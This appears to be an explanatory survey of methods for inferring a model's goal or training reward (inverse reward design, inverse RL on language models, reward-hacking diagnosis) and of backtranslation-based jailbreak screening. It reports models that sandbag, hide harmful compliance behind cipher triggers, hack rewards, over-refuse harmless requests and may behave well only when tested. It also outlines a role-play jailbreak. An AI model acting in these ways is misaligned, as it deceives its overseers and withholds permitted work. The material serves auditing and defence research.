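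The adapter's reports often omitted the conditions or got them wrong. Nine other models answered harmful requests only when the requests were in a cipher. The reports revealed the harmful compliance in seven of the nine, but did not mention the cipher. For two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33% of reports described some form of underperformance, compared with 16% for similar models without that behaviour. Many of these reports described a model that would answer questions on a certain subject correctly only if given a password, a detail that came from the adapter's training examples. The adapter also often reports behaviours that a model does not have.

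An auditor could still use such a report to decide which behaviour to investigate. Qin and colleagues' search and Shen and colleagues' training both need a suspected behaviour to start from, and a concealing model's reports might identify one even if they never identify the trigger.

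## Can a designer's intended goal be inferred from the reward they wrote?

A designer's intended goal can be partly inferred from the reward function they wrote. The function is good evidence of what they wanted in the situations they had in mind, but it may be weak evidence of what they wanted in others. Simulated robots that account for this limitation avoid some serious mistakes, though they can also become too cautious.

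The methods described so far mostly work back from what a model does. Inverse reward design works back from the proxy reward, the reward function a designer wrote, to the true reward, which expresses what the designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) explains the idea with Alice, an engineer programming a robot to reach a target. Alice expects dirt paths and grass lawns, so she rewards the robot for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later comes across lava, which she never considered. If it treats her reward function as a complete account of what she wants, it may drive into the lava.

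### The reward design problem and its inverse

A reward design problem has four parts:

- the true reward, which the designer knows only implicitly
- a training environment, meaning the world the designer has in mind, with its situations, possible actions and their consequences
- the set of proxy rewards that the designer could write
- a model of how the robot would behave under each proxy

The designer tries to choose the proxy reward whose resulting behaviour scores highest under the true reward. In the inverse problem, the robot knows the chosen proxy and everything else except the true reward, which it has to infer. Inverse reinforcement learning also tries to infer the true reward, but from behaviour instead of a proxy reward.

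Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares on a route. If w* is the list of true weights, the probability that the designer writes a proxy with weights w̃ for training environment M is

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × w* · φ̃)

Here φ̃ denotes the average feature counts of the robot's behaviour when it follows the proxy in M, so w* · φ̃ is the true value of that behaviour. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. When β is zero, they choose a proxy at random, and when it is high, they almost always choose one of the best. The proxy's weights matter only through the behaviour they produce in M.

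Bayes' rule then gives the posterior for any candidate true reward w:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) = sum over every possible proxy v of exp(β × w · φᵥ)

The normalising term, Z(w), measures how well all the available proxies would have done if w were the true reward. Without it, the method would favour any candidate that gives high scores to every route, whatever the designer wrote.

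This term is hard to compute because there may be infinitely many possible proxies, and finding out how the robot would behave under each one requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One draws a limited sample of proxies and adds up their terms. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over possible routes. This second method is equivalent to pretending that the designer demonstrated the proxy's behaviour β times, then running inverse reinforcement learning on the demonstrations.

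### Why the robot avoids lava

Suppose Alice's training map has a dirt route and a shorter grass route, and she can write only two proxies, one leading to each route. She writes the one that leads to the dirt route. Her preferred route is worth 2 points more to her than the other, and β is 1. If she wants to protect the grass, she chooses the dirt-route proxy with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. If she cares only about speed, the probability is 0.12.

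| What Alice might want | Prior | Likelihood of her proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect grass, avoid lava | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Protect grass, ignore lava | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Ignore grass, avoid lava | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Ignore grass, ignore lava | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The probability that the designer wants to protect the grass rises from 0.5 to 0.88, but the probability that she wants the robot to avoid lava stays at 0.5. No route on the training map crosses lava, so the lava count is zero under every proxy and the lava weight has no effect on the likelihood or the normalising term. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is therefore as wide as the prior.

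A robot that is unsure whether lava is bad may still cross it. Suppose that crossing a lava square is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 points, and that the time saved is worth 2 points. A robot that maximises the average reward would expect to gain 2 points, so it would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample several sets of weights from the posterior and have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. Crossing could lose 8 points, so the robot goes around.

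Rewards are relative, so the worst case depends on what the robot compares each route with. If it compares routes with staying at the start, it will tend to stay there when it is very uncertain. The researchers got the best results by comparing routes with the average features of the proxy's behaviour on the training map. Taking the worst case separately at each step, rather than over the whole route, also helped, because a single sample then has to capture the danger of only one type of terrain instead of all of them.

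### Experiments in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers compared how often a robot entered lava when it used inverse reward design and when it simply maximised the proxy reward.

In the simpler tests, the robot had a direct indicator for each type of terrain. One version reproduced Alice's oversight. The other used two sensors that agreed on the training map, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. A robot that followed the proxy reward as written could mistake lava for the target. Inverse reward design treated rewards based on either sensor as equally likely, so the cautious robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed. The method reliably avoided lava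 in both versions.

In the harder tests, the robot had no lava indicator and received 50 numbers for each square. The researchers wrote a proxy reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When they fitted the proxy directly to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, the results were similar to the simpler tests. When they first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did worse. The classifier had to give lava one of these three labels, and sometimes labelled it as the target.

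These results show that the inference can work when its assumptions largely hold. But the researchers supplied the proxies themselves, so the experiments do not show whether real designers make the kinds of mistakes the method assumes.

### Asking the designer to choose

A designer's final reward function shows which behaviour they consider best in the training environment, but not how they would rank the alternatives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking assistant. Its designer, Alice, adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants. She forgets to penalise overnight flights, so the assistant later books one she dislikes.

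Their method asks Alice to choose between a few reward functions. One might lead the assistant to choose an $8 daytime flight, and another a $6 overnight flight. Neither is her favourite, but if she picks the first, the method learns that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight. It selects the question with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about her answer − average uncertainty that would remain if one knew the true reward

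The second term rules out questions whose options Alice herself would struggle to choose between. Small sets of options also make the normalising term much faster to compute, because the sum covers only the rewards in the set.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on flight booking and on navigation around hot and cold objects. They measured regret, the true reward lost by not acting optimally, in 100 new environments. Even randomly chosen small questions led to lower regret than the original method after as few as five answers. Choosing questions for their information gain reduced regret substantially further and often identified the true reward completely. Having the designer set the weights of only one or a few features also worked well.

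Questions about the training environment still can't reveal what Alice thinks of lava if that environment contains none. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) addresses this by having the robot propose new environments. The robot selects the one expected to provide the most information about the true reward, and the designer writes a reward that works there. In a simulated driving task, 14 robotics experts used this method and two alternatives, one that proposed random environments and one that proposed those with the most nearby obstacles. Rewards designed with the paper's method led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and driving off the road. The proposed environments also exposed near misses that an automatic count of violations would have overlooked. But the robot can propose only environments that its simulator can generate, so someone still has to include lava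 among the possibilities.

### Writing one reward per environment

Designers usually need a reward that works in many environments, and a change that fixes one can break another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate proxy for each environment. One map may reveal how a designer ranks dirt and grass, and another how they rank grass and gravel. The method multiplies the likelihoods of all the proxies to get a single posterior:

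P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × P(w̃₂ | w, M₂) × …

Ratner and colleagues ran two studies with human participants, 30 designing rewards for navigation on a grid and 60 for a simulated robot arm. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time than writing one reward for all the environments, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. Regret in new environments was 69.8% lower. Some of this improvement might have come from treating rewards as evidence, so the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the single shared rewards. In the grid study, this reduced the shared rewards' regret, but the separate rewards still did better.

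In further grid tests with five types of terrain, separate rewards helped most when each map contained three or four of the types. With only two types per map, either approach was easy, and with all five, each separate reward was as hard to write as a shared one. Participants saw the route they were supposed to produce, so the studies don't measure how hard it is to decide what one wants. Because the robot planned with the average of the posterior, this version makes rewards easier to write but does not give the robot the caution that kept it out of the lava.

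### When the designer's mistakes are larger

Inverse reward design assumes that the proxy works well at least in the environment it was written for, which is not always true. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator where a designer might reward high average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But self-driving cars trained on this reward block the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway can move freely. A method that assumes the designer is competent would treat the blocked ramps as evidence of what the designer wanted.

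*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives a more recent example from simulated humanoid tasks, in which language models wrote and revised the rewards for training. The benchmark's own rewards for walking and crawling were easy to exploit. Of 67 trained policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the available score, and the two human raters judged all 9 unnatural. Scripts that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. Lowering β would make inverse reward design give such rewards less weight, but it would also discard useful evidence and would not correct for systematic mistakes, a problem Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave to future work.

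The method can also be wrong about which proxies the designer considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate the problem with a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper likes paying more. In experiments with demonstrated routes, they found that some errors of this kind made no difference on average, while the worst led the robot to infer nearly the opposite of the truth. They did not test written rewards, but the normalising term in inverse reward design relies on the same kind of assumption.

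### Unknown environments and missing rewards

The inference also depends on correctly identifying the environment the designer had in mind. If the robot's model of Alice's map wrongly included a shortcut through lava, the robot could treat a proxy that ignored lava as evidence that she considered lava harmless. Keeping a record of the training environments, as He and Dragan's method does, reduces this risk when the designer works from explicit examples, but helps less when the designer relies on a vague idea of typical conditions.

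The true reward must also be among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, a weighted sum of the three colours probably could not express what Alice wants. Mindermann and colleagues tested a similar mismatch, in which the true reward depended on combinations of features but the method considered only weighted sums. The posterior narrowed but regret was still high, so a narrow posterior does not guarantee that the inferred goal is correct. Allowing more complex rewards fixed the problem in their tests, even though the designer still answered questions about simple ones.

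### The cost of caution

A worst-case planner avoids anything unfamiliar, including things the designer would like. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. The newer method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) has a similar problem. It plans for the worst reward that still correlates with the proxy in familiar situations, but the correlation places no limit on how bad the reward could be in situations that the familiar behaviour never reaches.

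Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that the robot should ask the designer, as the later methods do. Asking is practical when the robot can stop and wait, but less so when it meets many unfamiliar things or has to act quickly.

Better background knowledge might also help, since a system that already knows about lava doesn't need to treat it as unknown. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) found that capable language models recognised lava in text versions of simple grid worlds without any explanation. But in another of these worlds, all four models tested took a hazardous shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points there on the visible reward, but 13.4 on a hidden score that measured what the designers intended. A system that can recognise hazards therefore still needs evidence about what its designer wants.

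### Rewards for language models

Nobody appears to have applied inverse reward design itself to a language model's reward. Computing the normalising term would require knowing how the model would behave under many alternative rewards, each of which might need a separate training run. He and Dragan note that even for robots, running reinforcement learning inside the inference is impractical without a more efficient approach. Many language models also learn from a reward model trained on human comparisons, so no single designer chose the weights. The closest equivalent to the training environment is the set of responses that people compared.

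Laidlaw and colleagues apply part of the idea to this case, assuming only that the proxy correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the language model before reinforcement learning. They then penalise the model during training for moving too far from that behaviour. In their test, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The original model scored 16.37 on the larger one, and training on the proxy without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. Training with the commonly used penalty, based on KL divergence, gave a score of 16.81, and an alternative that punishes large departures more heavily gave 16.94. This approach limits the damage from a faulty reward without inferring what the designer wanted.

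*The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which cites inverse reward design, uses Bayesian inference to examine a language model's objectives. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) infers a written description of a faulty reward from a first training run, then repeats the training with that description in the prompt so that the model discusses the reward in its reasoning. Like the optimised prompts that Biddulph and Carroll studied, such a description can reveal what the reward encourages, but a person still has to compare it with what the designer wanted.

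## Can a language model's training goal be inferred from its behaviour?

Researchers can compare a model's responses before and after training to partly infer what the training rewarded. The inferred rewards rank responses much like the real ones do, and training on them produces similar models. But many rewards fit the same behaviour, and the main studies have not tested whether an inferred reward predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations.

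Inverse reward design starts from a reward a designer wrote. Outside auditors rarely see the reward used to train a language model, so they have to start from its responses. They treat each response as an agent's action and ask what reward would have led training to favour it.

### How a reward changes the probabilities

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. For each prompt, training then looks for the policy p that maximises

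average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p_old)

Here p_old is the original model, KL is the divergence used earlier to compare prompts, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is

p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective. For any policy p, the objective becomes

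β × log Z(x) − β × KL(p ‖ p_new)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p_new, so no other policy scores as high. Solving for the reward also gives the formula that an investigator needs:

r(x, y) = β × log[p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

Suppose β is 0.1 and a prompt has two possible responses, each with a probability of 0.5 before training. After training, their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The first part of the formula gives 0.1 × log(0.8/0.5), or 0.047, for one response and 0.1 × log(0.2/0.5), or −0.092, for the other. Their rewards therefore differ by about 0.139. Their absolute levels remain unknown, because rewards of 10.047 and 9.908 would have produced the same probabilities.

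In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this relation to develop DPO, the training method that Li and colleagues applied to their investigators. They proved that two rewards lead to the same preferences and the same best policy if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. An investigator can therefore rank responses to one prompt, but can't tell whether training gave more reward for answering medical questions than for writing recipes. This hardly matters for a chatbot that answers whatever it receives, but it could matter for an agent that can influence which situations it faces next.

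An outsider may not know β either. If β were 0.2 in the example, the difference in reward would be 0.277. The formula also assumes that training found the best policy, which real training only approximates.

Even so, anyone who can read both models' probabilities can use the log ratio to score new responses. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared such scores from DPO-trained models with those of separately trained reward models. Both fitted the training data about equally well, but in five settings with different data, the log ratio was on average 3% less accurate than the reward models, and up to 7% less accurate.

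### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell described this ambiguity in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms its alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a single answer, but not necessarily the true one.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which rewards remain possible given various kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited data. If an agent always acts optimally, its policy is compatible with every reward that makes the same actions best. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more. Under the rule that Ramachandran and Amir assumed, it makes small mistakes more often than serious ones, so how often it takes each action shows how much worse that action is than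 the best one.

Even then, the reward could differ from the true one in two ways. One is called potential shaping:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Φ can assign any number to each situation, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. The added reward works like a deposit that the agent collects on entering a situation and repays on leaving it, so it doesn't change how the agent ranks courses of action.

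The other way is to move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or B with equal probability, and each is worth 1 point. A reward of 101 for A and −99 for B fits the agent's behaviour equally well. If the agent moves to an environment where the action always leads to B, the inferred reward for the action is −99 instead of 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that an inferred reward can be wrong by any amount wherever the odds of the outcomes have changed.

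That result holds only if rewards depend on outcomes as well as actions. It matters little for a model that writes a single response, because the outcome of adding a token to a text is certain. It matters more for an agent that sends emails or runs code.

Ambiguity about the reward can also be harmless. Any reward that fits the evidence is often good enough for an engineer who wants a policy for the environment the evidence came from, but usually not for an auditor who wants to predict behaviour in a different one.

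### Telling goals from mistakes

These results assume that the investigator knows how the agent turns its goal into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent by its reward and its planner, the process that turns the reward into a policy, including any biases. The investigator sees only the policy, and any reward can explain any policy because the planner might ignore the reward.

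Suppose that a chatbot praises every business plan it receives. Each row of the table explains this behaviour.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Praise earns a point | Picks the response with the highest reward |
| Praise loses a point | Picks the response with the lowest reward |
| Every response earns nothing | Gives praise whatever the reward is |
| Accurate advice earns a point | Aims for the highest reward but overrates business plans |

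Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both the reward and the planner. By this measure, the first three rows are among the simplest explanations, since they add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour. The last row needs further detail about how the chatbot misjudges plans.

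Realistic explanations of human behaviour need a lot of such detail. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers influenced how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are therefore more complex than the strange ones, but they do not prove it. They show that reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original, so simplicity cannot be used to tell a goal from its opposite. Watching the agent in more environments does not necessarily help, because the same constructions work there.

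They conclude that investigators need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For language models, knowing the training algorithm provides part of the missing information. In the log-ratio formula, the algorithm is the planner, and investigators know how it works. This helps them infer what training rewarded, but not how the trained model chooses its responses. A model that gives a wrong answer could still have been trying to answer accurately, or it could have been trying to mislead.

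### Narrowing the possibilities

Investigators can make an explicit assumption about rationality and test its predictions. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* assumes that a model usually picks the remark that best balances being informative, being kind and appearing to have a certain mix of those aims. In the tests, the model is told how many stars a speaker would really give something, such as a cake, and chooses among eight replies to a person who asks for the speaker's opinion. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the inferred weights as expected. On held-out data, the inferred weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. The assumption therefore has some predictive value, although random weights are a weak baseline.

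According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard assumptions about behaviour are wrong in most applications. Researchers have tried to correct them, either by adding known biases manually or by learning the planner from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate ambiguity and mistaken assumptions, except possibly in very narrow domains.

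Comparing behaviour across environments can also help, provided the agent's planner is understood. Amin, Jiang and Singh study a system that works for a person on a series of tasks and receives a demonstration whenever it acts worse than the person would. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of evidence reduces ambiguity if each rules out rewards that the other allows. An auditor might therefore learn more about a model's goal by testing it as both a chatbot and an agent than by collecting more chatbot responses.

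If several rewards still fit, investigators can report the whole range with a probability for each, as Ramachandran and Amir did for simple agents.

### Recovering a toxicity reward

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to recover a language model's reward. The researchers trained two very small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to reconstruct this reward without the classifier.

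Their method pairs non-toxic text from the trained model with toxic text from the original one. It learns a score that ranks the non-toxic text higher, with a heavier penalty for pairs ranked in the wrong order. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's hidden state, and the method learns only the weights.

The recovered scores correctly classified 84.15% of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one, slightly better than the original classifier. This accuracy measures agreement with the test labels, not with the original reward, so Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered scores. The table gives the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts.

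| Model | Before reward training | Trained on the original reward | Trained on the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% |

The smaller model provides the better evidence. The larger one hardly changed under the original reward, so a close match there doesn't mean much.

The ambiguity also appeared in practice. The method produced 60 versions of the score during training. Joselowitz and colleagues picked out eight that performed about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. They see this variety as an advantage because a developer can choose the version that suits a task, but it would be a limitation for an auditor who wants to know which reward trained the model.

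The researchers also sorted the training pairs by toxicity, which in effect specified what the method should detect. An auditor could have done this only if they already suspected that training had targeted toxicity.

### Measuring the remaining uncertainty

*The Alignment Auditor*, a 2025 paper that shares several authors with the previous study, estimates a posterior over rewards instead of a single reward. It again uses a toxicity classifier as the known reward, and tests models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, the method compares a response from the trained model with one from the original, and assumes that

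P(trained model's response is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × difference in reward))

The reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, and α is fixed in advance. The prior for each weight is centred on zero. The researchers divide the pairs into five batches and use the posterior from each batch as the prior for the next.

The average reward under the final posterior favoured the trained model's response in 75.2% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the hidden reward was for helpfulness instead, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

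For Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers also compared this five-round procedure with a separate single-round version. The five-round posterior was much narrower, with a log volume of −897 instead of −196, but accuracy was similar, at 75.2% and 76.0%. The difference in volume is large because it adds up small differences in many weights. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in the model's hidden state, the variance of a typical weight was about 29% lower. Mindermann and colleagues found with simulated designers that a posterior can also narrow around a wrong answer.

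The posterior was more useful for spotting unusual inputs. The researchers added irrelevant marker words to some prompts and tried to identify the affected responses. A toxicity classifier did little better than chance, with a ROC-AUC of about 0.55 to 0.58. The average inferred reward scored between 0.63 and 0.70, and the uncertainty about the reward scored between 0.86 and 0.88.

Uncertainty also rose with a response's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. This is largely a mathematical effect: when a reward is a weighted sum, uncertainty about the weights matters more for responses with extreme features. An auditor can therefore use the measure to identify unfamiliar responses, but it would not reveal a mistake about familiar ones.

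The most informative test was to train the original model on the inferred reward. Training on the reward from the first round of inference led to reward hacking, in which the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments unrelated to the prompt, such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward did. Accuracy on pairs also rose over the five rounds.

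### Finding the features behind reward hacking

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, need only sampled responses from the trained and original models to infer a reward. For each prompt, they mix one response from the trained model with four from the original. A separate network scores all five and learns to pick out the trained model's response:

P(response i came from the trained model) = exp(Rᵢ) / sum of exp(R) over all five

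If the trained model's response scores 2 and the other four each score 0, the network gives it a probability of 0.65. The unknown prompt term is the same for all five responses, so it cancels. With enough data, the scores approach the log ratio described above, without the factor β.

Beigi and colleagues tested this on versions of Llama 2 7B trained with five known reward models, using 50,000 prompts in the standard set-up. The inferred and real rewards agreed on which of two responses was better in 83.8% to 87.8% of cases, and their rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The researchers also trained new models on the inferred rewards and had GPT-4 compare them with the original trained models. The new models won 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected if the models were identical.

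A model can also copy behaviour this closely without an explicit reward. In a comparison of methods, a model trained by DPO to prefer the trained model's responses won 49.6% of the time, and one trained on the inferred reward won 48.1%. The inferred reward does, however, give researchers something to inspect.

The researchers inspect it by using a sparse autoencoder to split each score into contributions from separate features. They then collect known reward-hacking responses and flag features that raise the reward of these responses unusually strongly. For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, they flagged 22 features related to elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For a model that refused too many requests, they flagged 19, including stock refusals and hedging.

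The flagged features distinguished hacked responses from others with a ROC-AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 in three settings. The reward that the models had learned to exploit scored 0.68 to 0.72. Response length scored 0.79 where length was the problem, so a simple check does fairly well if the auditor already knows what to look for.

Beigi and colleagues also used the flagged features to repair the models. One method continues training with a reward that penalises those features and keeps the rest. It cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the suspected part of the reward changed the behaviour as predicted.

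The diagnosis requires about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking, so someone must already have noticed it. Biddulph and Carroll's optimised prompts, which describe in words what a reward encourages, need no such examples, but producing them requires the reward itself.

### Does an inferred reward describe a goal?

Training a similar model is weaker evidence of the original model's goal than it may appear. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their method produces a policy that performs nearly as well as an expert under the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Such a policy is enough for an engineer who wants good performance, but an auditor would still need to identify the goal.

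A reward that distinguishes two models' responses may not be a good guide to quality. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) inferred a reward from eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. It distinguished GPT-5.1's answers from those of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, with a ROC-AUC of 0.83 for answers for adults and 0.91 for answers for children. They then used the reward to choose the best of 16 answers from the smaller model. A judge preferred these to randomly chosen answers in only 54.1% of decided comparisons for adults and 62.7% for children. The researchers suggest that the 16 answers were often too similar for the choice to matter much.

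The toxicity studies and *IR³* mostly test inferred rewards on the kinds of prompts they were inferred from. A model that had learned to avoid toxic language only when a conversation looked like a test would respond to test prompts just like a model that always avoided it, so all these methods would infer the same reward for both. Even perfect knowledge of the training reward would not show whether the model represents that reward as a goal, because the log-ratio formula, which describes how a reward changes a model's probabilities, holds either way.

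A stronger test would be to take two rewards that fit the known behaviour equally well, find a situation in which they would score different responses highest, and see what the model does there. For example, if an auditor had inferred both rewards from chatbot conversations, the auditor might give the model tools and a long task. Another check is to audit a model with a deliberately planted objective and compare the inferred goal with the planted one.

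## Does guessing the request behind a response help to screen it?

Guessing the request can help when a disguised prompt gets past the first check. In tests from 2024, it stopped many harmful responses that simple filters missed. Its advantage over judging the response directly is less clear. In a 2025 test, systems that guessed the request let more harmful responses through.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a story. The attacker writes the prompt but has less control over the response. If a model produces a plan for stealing from a charity, the text will usually look like a plan for theft, however innocent the prompt seemed. A filter can therefore guess a plain request that would have led to the response, and judge that request instead of the actual prompt. The guess doesn't have to match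 the original wording, so this is easier than recovering a hidden prompt.

### The backtranslation defence

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a model already refuses harmful requests when they are worded plainly. Its defence has four steps.

1. The model answers the user's prompt. If it refuses, the user gets a standard refusal and the process ends.
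2. A second language model reads only the response and guesses the request behind it. Its instructions tell it to choose the most harmful request if several are possible.
3. The system calculates how probable the response is under the guessed request. If the fit is poor, it ignores the guess and returns the original response.
4. If the fit is good enough, the first model answers the guessed request. If it refuses, the user gets the standard refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original response.

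The third step averages the log-probabilities of the response's first 150 tokens. The researchers set the cut-off at −2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token. They applied this step only to open models because it requires token probabilities.

In one test, an attacker disguised a request for a plan to rob a charity as a role-play about a heist, and GPT-3.5 wrote the plan. A second model guessed from the plan that the request was "Steal from a high-value target". The guess left out the charity but kept enough of the meaning that GPT-3.5 refused it.

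### Effects on attacks and ordinary use

Wang and colleagues tried to obtain responses to 50 harmful requests, using a language model that repeatedly rewrites each prompt until it works. The table below gives the percentage of requests for which this attack succeeded. In the self-rating defence, the model under attack scores its own response for harm without seeing the prompt.

| Model | Attacker can practise against the defence | No defence | Self-rating | Backtranslation |
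|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 64% | 34% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 64% | 54% | 24% |
| Llama 2 13B | No | 36% | 18% | 2% |
| Llama 2 13B | Yes | 36% | 32% | 6% |
| Vicuna 13B | No | 92% | 68% | 6% |
| Vicuna 13B | Yes | 92% | 94% | 44% |

Vicuna had little safety training, which may explain why backtranslation failed more often on that model. Another defence, which adds a worked example to the prompt, beat backtranslation in three of five attack settings on GPT-3.5 but did much worse on Vicuna.

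These percentages probably understate the harm that got through, because GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 10 and an attack counted as successful only if the response scored 10. Scoring rules can change such results a lot. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that attacks using less common languages succeeded 96% of the time according to a check for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to another scorer. Many of the responses only translated the request back into English.

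To measure the effect on ordinary use, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers to 80 harmless prompts. The average fell from 8.71 to 8.60 for GPT-3.5, from 7.36 to 7.26 for Llama 2 and from 6.80 to 6.34 for Vicuna. Since the method returns either the original response or a refusal, most of the loss probably comes from refusing harmless requests. If a refusal scores 1, the drops correspond to wrongly refusing about 8% of requests for Vicuna and 1–2% for the other two. Without the third step, Vicuna's score fell to 6.11, a refusal rate of about 12% by the same calculation. Some of these refusals may occur because the system detects refusals by searching for certain phrases, including the single word "illegal", which could easily appear in a harmless answer about the law.

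### Models that work from answer to question

Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, developed Time-Reversed Language Models (TRLMs), which score or write questions when given an answer. There are three main variants:

- **TRLM-Fo** is an ordinary model with a prompt that asks which question the text answers.
- **TRLM-Ba** learned from text in reverse token order. It reads the answer from end to beginning, then writes the question the same way.
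- **TRLM-FoBa** learned from text in both orders and can work in either direction.

An ordinary model scores an answer by log p(answer | question), whereas a TRLM uses log p(question | answer). Bayes' rule shows how the two differ when several answers compete for the same question:

p(question | answer) ∝ p(answer | question) / p(answer)

Dividing by p(answer) penalises answers that are common across all questions. Suppose "It depends" has a probability of 0.10 for this question and 0.05 across all questions, while a specific answer has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.0001. The forward score is higher for "It depends", but the division gives 2 for "It depends" and 200 for the specific answer, so the backward score is higher for the specific answer.

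Backward scores also helped in practice. When Yerram and colleagues used TRLM-Ba to choose the best of 16 responses from Gemini Pro 1.0, its choices won 32.4% of comparisons with GPT-4's responses, after an adjustment for length. The choices of a comparable forward model won 24.3%, no better than a single response from Gemini. TRLM-Fo, which scores backward without being trained on reversed text, reached 29.2%, so much of the benefit came from the direction of scoring. Backward scoring was also much better than forward scoring at finding which sentence in a news article supported a given summary line.

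### Adding guessed questions to a filter

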